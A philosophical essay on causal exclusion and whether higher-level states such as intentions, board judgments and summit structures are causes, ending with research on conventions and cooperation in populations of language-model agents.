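Weslake, in *Difference-making, Closure, and Exclusion*, argues instead that realizers are normally causes alongside the states they realize. Like Jäger, he noticed that the original pigeon story leaves out how the target came to be crimson. List and Menzies find it natural to assume that the target would otherwise have been another shade of red. Weslake replies that nothing in the story supports this assumption, and that people judge the case the same way whichever alternative we stipulate.

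Weslake thinks the mistake is to require that every relevant alternative to a cause would have changed the effect. Suppose a plant dies because nobody waters it. A moderate amount of water would have saved it, but a flood would also have killed it. If every alternative had to make a difference, the lack of water would not be a cause of the plant's death. Weslake requires only that some relevant alternative would have made a difference, so the lack of water is a cause. So is the disc's being crimson, because Sophie would have ignored a blue disc, and so is the monkey's exact firing pattern, because with some other patterns the monkey would not have reached.

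List and Menzies have a partial answer, because their official definition considers only the closest alternatives. If the gardener would have given the plant a normal amount of water, they too can say that the lack of water killed it. But if this gardener drowns every plant he remembers to water, their definition implies that the lack of water made no difference, even though the plant died of thirst.

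Weslake also thinks we should reject the two exclusion principles together. There is good evidence that every caused event has sufficient physical conditions, and that some events also have causes that supervene on those conditions. That is evidence against Kim's principle, whichever theory of causation is right. It seems to count equally against the revised principle, because it is natural to think that a causally sufficient condition is a cause, though List and Menzies have to deny this.

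Weslake argues that "Sophie pecked because the disc was red" sounds better than "because it was crimson" because it is the better explanation. It tells us more about what else she would peck at, applies to more cases, and would have been just as good an explanation if the disc had been scarlet. Someone who mentions crimson misleadingly suggests that the shade mattered, but this does not make the causal claim false. It seems correct, for example, that the disc's being crimson rather than black caused her to peck.

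Marras and Yli-Vakkuri likewise accuse List and Menzies of confusing causes with good explanations. "The cause of lung cancer causes lung cancer" may be true, but it explains nothing. They would treat the two conditionals as a requirement on causal explanation, not as a definition of causation. They also object to the claim that nonreductive physicalists such as Fodor believed in the causal autonomy of higher-level properties. Fodor defended the autonomy of the special sciences' *explanations*, and thought that higher-level properties have their effects through physical mechanisms. They are right about Fodor, but List and Menzies could be right about causation even if no earlier physicalist had agreed with them.

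### Does the arm move without a physical cause?

If the monkey's intention excludes its neural realizer as a cause of the reach, it rules out the most obvious physical cause. Bermúdez and Cahen (2015) argue in *Mental Causation and Exclusion* that this leaves Menzies with three bad options.

He can accept that some physical events have no physical cause. Bermúdez and Cahen think no physicalist should, because causal closure is the main reason to be a physicalist.

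He can weaken closure to require only that every physical event have a sufficient physical condition, whether or not that condition is a cause. But he must then say what explains the reach. If the intention explains it, physics cannot explain every physical event. If the firing pattern explains it, an explanation can cite something without which the event would still have happened.

Or he can hold that intentions always depend on their exact realizers, so that both are causes. But then any small change of realizer would have prevented the reach, which largely undermines the idea that intentions are multiply realizable.

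In *The Causal Closure Argument is No Threat to Non-Reductive Physicalism*, Menzies (2015) replies by distinguishing two closure principles. He is willing to grant that every physical effect has a sufficient physical condition, but denies that such a condition has to be a cause. A moving car's shadow at one moment is sufficient, given the circumstances, for its shadow a little further on, yet the first shadow does not cause the second. He rejects as false the other principle, that every physical effect has a physical difference-making cause. Rejecting it does not require a soul to interfere with the neurons, since a complete physical state sufficient for the reach is always present.

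The question about explanation remains, but it depends on the assumption that we want to explain only why the monkey reached. A physiologist may also want to know why its arm took a particular path at a particular moment, and the exact firing pattern may well make a difference to that. Bermúdez and Cahen allow that an excluded realizer can have other effects. The monkey's average firing rates can still count as a physical cause of the reach.

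### Averages and spare realizers

Lawrence Shapiro thinks these averages undermine the idea of realization-insensitivity. In *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion* (2012), he argues that different firing patterns in Andersen's monkeys realize the same intention because they share an average rate. If so, the average rate is the real realizer, and the differences between the patterns are irrelevant. The intention and the average rate occur in the same situations and make the same difference to the reach, so neither excludes the other.

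If the realizers are instead really different, say two kinds of neuron, then the intention excludes the first kind as a cause only if the second kind would take over if the first were absent. Shapiro sees no reason to believe that monkeys have spare realizers that appear whenever the usual one is missing. Realization-insensitivity thus seems to require either realizers that are not really different or an implausible backup.

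List and Menzies can accept the first half of this dilemma, since they allow that some intentions may be identical with neural states. But they would then lose their argument for *nonreductive* physicalism, at least in the monkey's case, because they would be protecting the intention's causal role by reducing the intention to a neural state, much as Kim did.

### Production and ordinary judgment

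The critics so far have all accepted some version of difference-making. Kim could object that by causation he meant production, and that List and Menzies have changed the subject, because no theorem about conditionals shows that the intention *produces* anything. But he also wrote that one can appreciate the exclusion problem without a mechanical view of causation.

The objection is correct about what List and Menzies have proved, but it saves Kim's conclusion only if no relation other than production deserves to be called causation. The neglected plant suggests that another relation does, since no process runs from the gardener's failure to water it to its death. A defender of production must either deny that the neglect caused the death or accept a second kind of causation, in which case intentions may be causes of that kind. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri add that scientists who explicitly investigate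 causes, for example whether smoking causes lung cancer, mostly work in the special sciences. A naturalist therefore has little reason to start from a notion of causation on which only physics can find causes.

Weslake goes further and treats the evidence that higher-level states have effects as evidence against the production view. Kim can resist this because the evidence shows only that thoughts have effects, which he accepts in most cases, and not that thoughts are distinct from physical states.

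Kim also claimed that exclusion arises from "a perfectly intuitive and ordinary understanding of the causal relation". Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo, in *Experiments on Causal Exclusion*, tested this claim on people in the United States recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The participants read about an imaginary planet where lizards get arteritis, or small tears in their arteries, from eating a plant called a yorgi. In one version, all yorgis consist of heavy alpha-molecules, which bump against the arteries and crack them. In the other, some yorgis consist of alpha-molecules and others of sharp beta-molecules, which cut the arteries, so being a yorgi is multiply realized. In both versions, a lizard then eats a yorgi made of alpha-molecules and gets arteritis. Other participants in the first two experiments read a similar story about rocks.

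In the first experiment, 68 people chose whether the plant caused arteritis because it was a yorgi or because it was made of alpha-molecules. They clearly preferred the molecular answer when yorgis had only one possible realizer, but showed no significant preference when there were two. If they shared Kim's intuition, they should have preferred the molecular answer when there were two.

The second experiment had 322 participants, who could also say that both answers were true. The researchers varied the wording, asking why the plant "made the difference" to the arteritis, "caused" it or "physically produced" it. The table gives the answers for the version with two realizers, among participants who agreed that the plant or rock was nothing more than an assemblage of its molecules or particles.

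| Wording | Both answers true | Only the lower-level answer | Only the higher-level answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the difference | 54.8% | 22.6% | 22.6% |
| Caused | 70.0% | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| Physically produced | 77.4% | 12.9% | 9.7% |

Few people gave Kim's answer, that only the molecules were responsible, even when asked about physical production. But few gave List and Menzies's answer either.

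In the third experiment, with 218 people, arteritis was multiply realizable too. Beta-molecules caused tiny holes in the arteries, and alpha-molecules stretched them. When asked about a lizard with arteritis, most people again accepted both causes. When asked about the holes, 64% to 71% of those who read about two realizers and accepted the "nothing more than" statement chose only the molecules. This seems to match Kim's intuition, but it also fits proportionality, since a yorgi of the other kind would have caused no holes.

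These results weaken Kim's appeal to ordinary intuition, but they cannot show that his principle is false, because most people could be wrong about causation. They are also awkward for List and Menzies, who appeal to intuitions about the pigeon, though their main argument is about scientific practice. Weslake's view fits the answers best, but each answer used the word "because", so participants may have been judging explanations, and Weslake's view depends on the distinction between causes and explanations. Blanchard and colleagues also point out that the stories described only two realizers, each with a detailed mechanism. People might be less willing to count a realizer as a cause if there were thousands of others and nobody knew how they worked.

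### From pigeons to boards

Jäger's two discs have a counterpart in the company that sued its rival. Suppose the board voted four to one because three directors always follow the chair, while the fifth opposes every lawsuit. If that exact pattern of votes had not occurred, the chair would have voted no, the three would have followed, and there would have been no suit. So the exact pattern made a difference, as did the company's intention. This refutes the stronger claim that the intention was a cause and the exact pattern was not, but it doesn't threaten the company's causal role. Weslake's argument has the same consequence for boards whose members vote independently.

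Jäger's repaired account rules out the exact pattern as the cause, because another majority would also have led to a suit. But its restriction on disjunctive events could cause trouble for other groups. Under that restriction, a badly disjunctive property cannot be used to show that its realizer was too specific, so the wild disjunction that Sawyer relied on would weaken a social property's claim to be the cause.

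The objection to weak centering is more serious for groups than for brains, because a director who changes her vote is a clearer departure from the actual situation than a slightly early spike. Anyone who applies List and Menzies's test to a board therefore needs a reason to put worlds with other majorities in the innermost sphere. The closure objection is much weaker for groups, because closure is much less plausible for a group's members than for physics. Bermúdez and Cahen note that List and Kai Spiekermann treat closure in social science as a contingent principle, true of some systems and false of others.

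Shapiro's dilemma also changes. Spare realizers are not magical in an organization that appoints deputies. But in a board that decides by majority, the counterpart of the average firing rate is the fact that at least three of the five directors voted to sue. If the vote settles what the company intends, this fact makes a difference in the same situations as the company's intention. An individualist can say that it is simply a fact about the directors, but it is not a fact about any one of them, and if it is identical with the company's intention, then that intention caused the suit.

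## A company board and its safety device: the group's judgment as cause

Most of the directors who made the company sue its rival wanted a lawsuit. By contrast, List's *Do group agents have free will?* describes a board that decides to install a safety device even though every member personally thinks the company shouldn't. If the board's judgment caused the installation, it can't have done so through a director's matching judgment, because no director had one.

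The board has three members. They agree that the company should install the device (S) if and only if three premises are all true: the danger is serious (P), the device is effective (Q), and the company can bear the cost (R). They disagree about which premises are true.

| | P: serious danger | Q: effective device | R: bearable cost | S: install it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
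| Member B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Board | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, by inference |

The board uses the premise-based procedure, so it votes on the premises and accepts the conclusion that follows. It therefore judges that the company should install the device. In a direct vote on S, the members would have rejected the device three to nothing, so their opinions determine the board's judgment only together with the procedure they have accepted.

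### List's three reasons

List needs the board's judgment to be a cause because he thinks free will requires causal control over one's actions, as well as intentions and alternatives to choose from. He tests for causal control with the usual pair of difference-making conditionals. The negative conditional is that the company would not have installed the device if the board had not intended to. The positive conditional is that the company would still have installed it if the board had had the same intention in slightly different circumstances.

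List thinks that both are true in typical cases of corporate action, and that no such pair needs to be true of the members' individual attitudes. He gives three reasons:

1. Many different profiles of individual attitudes can give a group the same attitude, so the group's action can stay the same while the members' attitudes vary.
2. No member need be pivotal, meaning that the result may not depend on any one person's vote, especially in a large group.
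3. No member need share the group's attitude, so there may be nobody whose own intention to install the device could have caused its installation.

He adds that a group can commit itself in stages. If the board had settled the question of the danger in January, the device's effectiveness in March and its cost in June, it might be bound to a purchase that almost nobody would support in an open vote in July.

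The fact that no member shares the board's view of S only rules out explaining the installation by a member's belief that the company should install the device. The members' votes on the premises may still have caused the installation, even though nobody cast them to get the device. To exclude those votes, List has to rely on the variety of profiles and the absence of pivotal members, both of which can be checked by counting.

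### Counting the profiles

Three members each vote yes or no on three premises, which gives nine votes and 2⁹ = 512 possible profiles if we consider only how the members vote. A premise passes in four of the eight ways the members can vote on it: one unanimous yes vote and three votes with a single dissenter. So all three premises pass in 4³ = 64 profiles, and these commit the board to installing the device.

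If each member draws the agreed conclusion from his or her own votes, all three members favor the device in only one of the 64 profiles. Two favor it in 21, one favors it in 36, and nobody favors it in 6. In those last six profiles, every member rejects at least one premise. No premise can lose more than one vote, so each member must reject a different premise, which can happen in 3! = 6 ways. So in 42 of the 64 profiles, the board approves a device that most of its members oppose. These counts are not probabilities, since directors who have read the same engineer's report will tend to agree.

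List is right that many profiles could have given the board its judgment, but most of the 64 are far from the actual one, and the difference-making test depends on the nearest alternatives. Suppose for now that these are the nine profiles that differ from the actual one by a single vote. In three of them, a no vote becomes a yes, so that premise passes unanimously and the decision stands. In the other six, a yes vote becomes a no, so that premise fails and the company does not install the device.

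This is enough for realization-insensitivity as List and Menzies define it, since the company still installs the device in some of the closest situations where a different profile realizes the board's judgment. The exact profile therefore isn't a difference-making cause. This result depends on the three harmless changes being among the closest alternatives. If they were not, the exact profile would be a cause as well. Each of the three changes also turns one member into a supporter of the device, so the example loses its striking feature, that the board approves a device nobody wants. At least four votes would have to change to reach another profile with that feature.

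The board could easily have reached the opposite judgment, but the installation depends on the judgment much more reliably than the judgment depends on the votes. In all three neighboring profiles that preserve the judgment, the company still installs the device. The six changes that prevent the installation do so by changing the judgment, as we would expect from the negative conditional. So the fact that the vote could easily have gone the other way is not evidence against the judgment as a cause.

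Counting votes is also only one way to measure closeness. Suppose the three no votes came from long-held convictions and every yes vote was hesitant. The closest alternatives would then all be among the six that overturn the decision, so the exact profile would make a difference too, as the crimson disc did when the only other disc was blue. List accepts that this can happen in what he calls a knife-edge situation. He says corporate causation requires only that the group's intention be a difference-making cause, even if the profile is one too.

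### Six pivotal votes

Each of the six yes votes in List's example is pivotal, so one of his three reasons, the absence of pivotal members, doesn't apply to it. He makes an exception for majorities of one, and every premise here passes by one vote. Each premise must pass by two votes to one for a three-member board that decides by these three premises to approve a device that all its members oppose.

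A voted that the danger is serious. Whether that vote caused the company to install the safety device depends on which situations share the innermost sphere with the actual one. If the sphere contains only the actual situation, the vote passes both halves of the test. A voted yes and the company installed the device, and in the closest situation where A votes no, the board rejects the premise and the company doesn't install it.

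Suppose the innermost sphere also includes the nine neighboring profiles. A still votes yes on the danger in eight of them, but in five of those eight another yes vote has become a no, and the company doesn't install the device. A's yes vote no longer guarantees the installation, so it is no longer a cause, even though nothing about A or the vote has changed.

The table extends the comparison to other candidates and to an even wider sphere that also contains the 36 profiles differing from the actual one by two votes. Its entries are based on the assumption that the company installs the device whenever the board judges that it should.

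| Candidate cause | Only the actual situation | Also one-vote changes | Also two-vote changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board's judgment | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| The exact profile of nine votes | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| A's yes vote on the danger | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| The six yes votes together | Cause | Cause | Not a cause |

The six yes votes together are a more serious rival to the board's judgment than the exact profile, because they leave out the three no votes, which did nothing to bring about the installation. Within one vote of the actual profile, the six yes votes are all present exactly when the board approves the device. The board can approve it without all six only if two or more votes change. For example, if A switches to no on the danger and C switches to yes, the premise still passes by two to one, but one of the original six yes votes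 is gone. Six of the 36 two-vote changes are swaps of this kind. List's claim that the conditionals need not hold at the individual level is therefore true of this rival only if the innermost sphere includes such swaps, and List does not specify whether it does.

The board's judgment does have one advantage, since it passes the test however wide we make the sphere. This matters because critics such as Jäger complain that List and Menzies never fix the sphere's width. But an individualist can claim the same advantage for the fact that at least two members accepted each premise, which holds in the same 64 profiles as the judgment.

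The board's judgment and the fact about its members can still differ in which conditionals they satisfy if the procedure might easily have been different. Suppose the chair nearly asked for a direct vote on the device. If the chair had done so, at least two members would still have accepted each premise, but the board would have rejected the device and the company wouldn't have installed it. The fact about the members therefore fails the positive conditional, while the board's judgment passes it. The individualist can repair the description by adding that the members follow the premise-based procedure. It then covers the members' opinions and how they combine them, which is close to describing how this board forms its judgment.

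None of this makes it natural to say that A's vote did nothing. Without it there would have been no device, and Weslake's more permissive account would count it as a cause for that reason. The wide sphere delivers List's preferred verdict on individual votes by refusing to call any of the six a cause, even though each was necessary in the circumstances. (Whether A is responsible for the installation is a further question.)

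### Ninety-nine members

The example works better with a larger board. Suppose the board has 99 members, with 33 who think as A does, 33 as B does and 33 as C does. Each premise passes by 66 votes to 33, and still nobody favors the device. Changing any one of the 297 votes would leave the decision standing. To overturn it, 17 members would have to switch from yes to no on the same premise.

All three of List's reasons apply here. The exact profile makes no difference. No single vote makes a difference either, whichever of the three spheres we use, because the premise would have passed without that vote. With three premises, the smallest board in which nobody favors the device and nobody is pivotal has nine members.

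A more lopsided vote would make the decision harder to overturn, but it would also bring the members' own views closer to the group's judgment. If each of three premises passed by 90 to 9, there would be only 27 no votes, so at least 72 of the 99 members would accept every premise and favor the device. An individualist could then say that the company installed it because most members wanted it. For the votes to be this lopsided while most members oppose the device, the decision has to rest on more premises. If ten directors each reject a different one of ten required premises, every premise passes by nine to one, but all ten directors oppose the result. Large organizations often divide a decision into many parts, so List's argument may suit them better than it suits his board of three.

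### Members who vote strategically

Because their votes are pivotal, members may also be tempted to vote against their beliefs. A thinks the danger is serious and the device is effective but too expensive. If A mainly wants to stop the purchase, A can do so by voting that the danger isn't serious. B and C can each do the same by rejecting a premise they believe. Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, argues that members will often vote this way, and that treating the group as an agent hides this.

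His main case is a committee deciding whether to give a junior academic tenure. The three members agree that she should get it if and only if she is both a good researcher and a good teacher. The first member thinks she is both, the second thinks she is only a good researcher, and the third only a good teacher. If all three vote honestly, the premise-based procedure gives her tenure but a direct vote denies it, so the outcome seems to depend on more than the members' attitudes.

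Moen replies that the decision depends on what the members care about. If the two doubters care most about the outcome, they will vote against both premises, and the candidate will be denied tenure under either procedure. If they care most about having the committee endorse the merits they see in her, they will vote for tenure even in a direct vote, and she will get it under either procedure. So the members' preferences explain the decision, and the supposed group mind adds nothing to the explanation.

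A further problem is that strategic votes can give a group beliefs that none of its members hold. Moen's *Redundant Group Agency* describes a political party whose three members all believe that greenhouse gas emissions cause global warming. Two of them don't want the party to support cutting emissions. To keep the party from being committed to that policy, they vote to deny that emissions cause warming, and the party adopts the denial. An outsider who treated the party as a rational agent with access to the evidence would have predicted the opposite, and could explain the denial only by looking at what the members were trying to do.

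In a brief reply, List grants that some explanations require us to look inside the group, and claims only that others in the social sciences require group agents. That is a fair limit on Moen's conclusion, but it doesn't address the worry that a group's attitudes will be poor guides to its behavior.

Strategic voting mostly affects how a group gets its attitude. Suppose A votes down the danger premise. The board then judges that the company should not install the device, and the company doesn't install it. If the board had judged otherwise, the company would have installed it. Both conditionals still hold, and the cause is now the judgment against installing. A's motives explain why the board reached that judgment, but an earlier cause of a judgment doesn't compete with the judgment as a cause of what the company does.

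The objection is more serious for the board's judgments on the premises. Suppose Moen's party is looking for a new headquarters, and its members refuse to buy a building on a low-lying coast because they expect the sea to rise. The party's official denial of global warming would then have affected only one policy vote. We normally expect a belief to guide many actions, so it is doubtful whether something with so narrow an influence is a belief. The judgment that the company should install the device is less vulnerable to the objection, because it needs to guide only one project.

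How common the problem is depends on the group's size and on how much its members mind lying. List and Pettit suggest building a culture in which members approve of one another's honesty, though Moen points out that they admit it is hard to see how. Members would have to know each other's real opinions and disapprove of strategic votes, which is unlikely when most of them like the result. Choosing a better procedure won't remove the opportunity to vote strategically either. Moen cites a theorem by Franz Dietrich and List which implies that, under a few modest conditions, any procedure for deciding logically connected questions is open to manipulation unless one member dictates the result. But in the body of 99, nobody can stop the device alone, so if the others are voting honestly, even a slight preference for honesty gives each member reason to do the same. The board of three, by contrast,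 is about as exposed to strategic voting as a group can be.

Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, also points to the power of whoever sets the agenda. If the chair puts only the device to a vote, the board unanimously rejects it, but if the chair puts the three premises to a vote, the board gets the device. Moen thinks we can understand either outcome as what the agenda setter wanted. This explanation is too easy, because it attributes to the chair whatever preference fits the result. The chair may have followed the company's usual practice, and we would need separate evidence to know. Moen is more convincing when he says that the comparison between groups and brains is imperfect because neurons, unlike members, are not strategic agents. However, the difference-making test does not depend on whether the parts of a system have aims of their own.

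### Is the judgment distinct from the action?

The two conditionals can both be true without causation. If a man had married, he would not be a bachelor, and as long as he stays unmarried he will be one. But his being unmarried doesn't cause him to be a bachelor, because it is part of what being a bachelor is. List's negative conditional, that the corporate action would not take place without the corporate intention, may be true for the same sort of reason. If an action counts as the company's own only when it comes from the company's intention, the conditional is true by definition.

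Philosophers of action disagree about whether intentions cause actions. Kenneth Silver, who asks whether groups can perform actions, describes actions as "caused or constituted by" mental states. If the board's intention partly constitutes the company's action, it is part of that action and can't cause the whole. This problem is most serious when the action is the board's *deciding* to install the device. Under the premise-based procedure, the board has made that decision as soon as the third premise passes, so its judgment and its decision don't seem separate enough for one to cause the other.

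We can avoid this by describing the effect without mentioning the board, for example as the device being bolted to the factory wall by the end of the year. This happens weeks after the vote, and only because a manager places an order and a contractor turns up. The negative conditional can now be false. If the company's insurer was about to demand the same device, it would have been on the wall whatever the board thought. We would have to ask the insurer to find out, since we couldn't work it out from any definition of corporate action.

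The positive conditional also becomes open to question, and here the members' opposition counts against List. A board whose members all dislike its decision may delay the order, ask for another estimate or reopen the matter at the next meeting. The conditional holds only if the device is installed in nearby circumstances where the board makes the same judgment, as well as in the actual ones, and that requires people who think the purchase is a mistake to go through with it anyway.

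## Replacing the members: a climate summit and populations of language models

The counts for the board varied how the same three directors voted. Replacing the directors is a harder test because it can take the group much further from its actual state than changing their votes can. New directors would still produce one of the 512 voting patterns, but they might also reject the premise-based procedure, distrust the manager or refuse to deal with this contractor.

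A group can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose a small church meets every week because its founder holds it together. It meets whatever her mood or her doubts about doctrine, but with anyone else in charge it would have dissolved within a year. The meetings therefore depend on the founder but not on her exact state of mind. List and Menzies's definition doesn't require a cause to survive the replacement of members, because their conditionals concern only the closest situations, and a situation with entirely different people is rarely among them.

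### Would other negotiators have saved Copenhagen?

In December 2009, representatives of more than 190 countries met in Copenhagen to negotiate a climate agreement but left without a binding treaty. List and Spiekermann (2013), in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*, argue that, for structural reasons, the summit would have failed even with different negotiators.

They cite two different accounts of climate diplomacy. A report in *Der Spiegel*, "How China and India Sabotaged the UN Climate Summit", used sound recordings to reconstruct a closed meeting of leaders. David Victor, in *Global Warming Gridlock*, blames the way governments set up the talks, in which too many countries tried to agree on binding limits and a few objectors could block a decision. If Victor is right, other people in the same positions would have said much the same things or failed in some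 other way.

Suppose each of 190 countries could have sent either of two people. Replacing one negotiator at a time gives 190 alternative conferences, while replacing any combination gives 2¹⁹⁰ − 1. The structural explanation should apply to nearly all of these alternatives, but the recordings are only of the conference that took place.

List and Spiekermann use this kind of robustness to reconcile two views that political scientists often treat as rivals. Supervenience individualism holds that facts about individuals and their relations settle all the social facts. Causal-explanatory holism holds that some social outcomes have social-level causes that an individual-level explanation would miss. These views are compatible because what determines the social facts can differ from what makes a difference to an outcome. If the summit would have failed with many other combinations of negotiators,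 then the actual combination was sufficient for the failure but did not make the difference to it. That can be true even if the summit consisted only of people and their relations.

On this account, a system needs higher-level explanation when its higher-level properties are multiply realizable and some causal relations involving them are microrealization-robust, which is List and Spiekermann's term for realization-insensitive. When an outcome depends on the exact realizer, the right explanation is at the individual level. This would be so if a summit collapsed because one president walked out over a personal insult, when any other president would have stayed. The right level of explanation varies from case to case, as it does with minds and brains. List and Spiekermann take their examples from ethnic conflict, social networks and international relations.

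Whether Copenhagen is a good example depends on how far the replacement goes. Some heads of government, including Barack Obama, negotiated in person, but another American president would have faced the same Senate, where a treaty needs a two-thirds majority. Senators are individuals too, and so are their voters. If we replaced enough of them, the national interests that made agreement difficult would change. "Other negotiators" therefore has to mean replacing the people in certain positions while keeping everyone else the same, and an individualist can say that the structure consists largely of the people who were kept.

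Replacing the negotiators also tests only one of the two conditionals, that the summit would have failed with this structure. For the structure to make a difference, it must also be true that the summit would have succeeded with a different structure. The Paris conference of 2015 offers some evidence, because nearly as many countries took part, again needed consensus, and reached an agreement. So the number of countries and the consensus rule cannot have been enough for failure. In Paris each country set its own emissions target, which fits a structural explanation that stresses the kind of treaty the negotiators wanted. But China, India and France had new leaders by then, and the American and Chinese governments had announced their targets together a year earlier. Two summits are too few to separate these explanations.

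### Keeping an attitude while the people change

The conference in this example failed because of its structure, not because of anything it believed or intended. To apply the test to a group attitude, we have to replace the people while keeping the attitude, which is harder than keeping a voting rule.

Suppose all five directors of the company that sued its rival had resigned the day after the vote, before anyone filed the complaint. If the decision existed only in their heads, it would have left with them, and we could not hold the intention fixed and ask whether it would still have led to a suit. The company can keep its intention if it has a record of the vote, a procedure that makes the old board's resolutions binding until a new board repeals them, and perhaps earlier commitments, such as a contract with a law firm. The lawyer would then still have her instructions, even though the new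 directors may never have read the patent.

The timing of the replacement matters. If other directors had been in office before the vote, the company might never have decided to sue. That would show that the intention depended on the actual directors, but not that the suit still depended on them once the company had the intention. The Copenhagen case also replaces members before the group forms its attitude, since the other negotiators would have been there from the start. For a group attitude to be a cause that doesn't depend on particular members, its effect must still follow when those members are replaced after the attitude has formed.

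### Twenty-four agents choose a name

Researchers can rerun a group of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, as often as they like, while a summit can't be rerun with other people. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) uses groups of such agents to study how a group settles on a convention. Each agent is one running copy of a model with its own record of what has happened to it.

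Two agents, picked at random, each choose a name from the same list, which in most runs consisted of single letters. If the choices match, each agent gains 100 points, and if not, each loses 50. An agent sees its last five encounters, including its partners' choices, and is then paired with another agent. The instructions don't mention a wider population, and nothing rewards agreement across the group. The researchers shuffled the list for every choice so that no name had the advantage of always coming first.

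The standard population had 24 agents choosing from ten names. Each population ran on a single model, either Llama 2, Llama 3 or Llama 3.1 from Meta, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. The agents always came to agree on one name, after about 15 rounds with three of the models and longer with Llama 2. Populations of Llama 3 also reached agreement with 200 agents, and with all 26 letters to choose from.

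Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to Q and M to find out why some names won more often than others. Agents with no history chose the two letters about equally often, but populations of these agents settled on one letter more often than the other. They then started populations in full agreement on one letter and added committed agents that always chose the other. The last two columns give the number of committed agents needed to overturn each convention.

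| Model | First choices for M | Runs ending on M | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 agents who all used Q soon abandoned it without outside pressure. The evidence of a collective bias is weak for Claude, since 40 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. The Llama 3 thresholds each come from three runs, with a larger population and a shorter memory, so they are only roughly comparable with the others.

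The bias can be traced to how each agent responds to its history. A Llama 3.1 agent that first played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 84.8% of the time. After the same history with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. A test of the agent's first choice could not reveal this asymmetry. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) measured how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible history, and used those probabilities to simulate whole populations. The simulations closely matched populations of real agents.

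An individualist should welcome this result, because the agents' individual responses and the random order of their meetings account for what the population does. But the population may not do what its members initially prefer. A single Llama agent choosing between "straight" and "gay" leaned toward "straight", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". This resembles the case of the board that bought a safety device no director wanted, except that the agents had no procedure for combining their choices.

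### Which members matter?

Several of these results show that the outcome did not depend on particular members. All 40 populations of Llama 3.1 settled on M, although different agents met in a different order each time and about half the agents began with Q. An established M also persisted despite some committed dissenters, and in the Claude populations it took five to overturn it. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that six committed agents among 24 completely replaced a convention within 162 interactions.

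Other results show the opposite. One committed agent among 48 was enough to overturn Q in a Llama 3 population, so that convention survived only as long as every member went along with it. Depending on the model, the number of dissenters needed to overturn M ranged from an eighth of the population to two thirds. When Flint and colleagues had populations choose between "her" and "his", those running on Qwen and Phi settled on "her" and those running on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preferences. Above a certain size, which varied from two agents to about 10,000, every population that reached agreement chose the same word each time. The choice in a large enough population can therefore depend on which model the agents run on, but not on which agents happen to meet first.

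A naming convention isn't yet a group attitude either. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) follows the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri in holding that a norm requires people to behave alike and to have expectations about what others do and what one ought to do. Agents who don't know they belong to a population can hardly have expectations about it. The convention is closer to the structure at Copenhagen, except that researchers can replace the participants and see what happens.

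### Swapping the models

Ashery and colleagues never mixed models within a population, but several research groups did in 2026. The cleanest swap is in Saab and Abdallah's *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026). Eight of ten agents ran on Qwen models of various sizes, and the other two ran on either TinyLlama or Yi. With random pairing and a memory of three encounters, the populations with TinyLlama reached a lasting consensus in all three runs. The populations with Yi reached full agreement at some point in all three runs but never kept it through the last 20 rounds.

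Yi agents can coordinate with each other. In groups made up only of Yi agents, with random pairing, 17 of 18 runs ended in agreement. The trouble came from combining different models, so it could not have been predicted by testing each model separately. There were only three runs per group, but the result is a good example of a group whose behavior depends on the identity of two of its ten members.

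Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, asked whose convention wins when the members start out divided. They put eight agents from each of three models in a population and filled each agent's memory with its own model's label, a meaningless string of five letters. They ran 108 trials for each of seven model families. In every family, the strongest model's label won most often. With only two models, the larger one won between 67% and 83% of the trials. Three models of similar size from different families split the wins much more evenly, at 39%, 36% and 25%.

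The likely reason is that larger models repeat the majority label in their memory more consistently, so they give up their own label more slowly. Minegishi and colleagues also found that chance decided the winner in populations running on one model. They used other models, meaningless strings and no rewards, so this need not contradict M's 40 wins out of 40. Their result suggests that not all such populations are biased toward particular names.

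A game modeled on climate negotiations more closely resembles Copenhagen. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six agents each began with 40 units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund fell short of 120, they risked losing whatever they had kept. Six agents who each contribute a fair share of 2 per round reach exactly 120, so if one of them contributes nothing in the last round, the fund holds 118 and the group fails. This often happened in groups that mixed different models. Groups that had contributed more than necessary could still reach the target.

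The rules, the target and the number of players were the same in the groups that failed and the groups that succeeded, so this structure alone did not determine the outcome. By List and Spiekermann's criterion, the failure of a group that was heading for exactly 120 needs an individual-level explanation, because replacing one player would have prevented it. The structure still matters, since the group could have met a lower target despite the shortfall.

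Replacing a group's members doesn't always change what the group does. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that groups of language models can partly reproduce the overall pattern of cooperation in human groups while following different individual rules. This is multiple realizability across very different kinds of member. But levels of cooperation differed markedly between model families, so the pattern survives only some replacements. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) found that, in a separate coordination task, groups of models kept changing their answers much more than human groups did, whether or not the groups mixed models.

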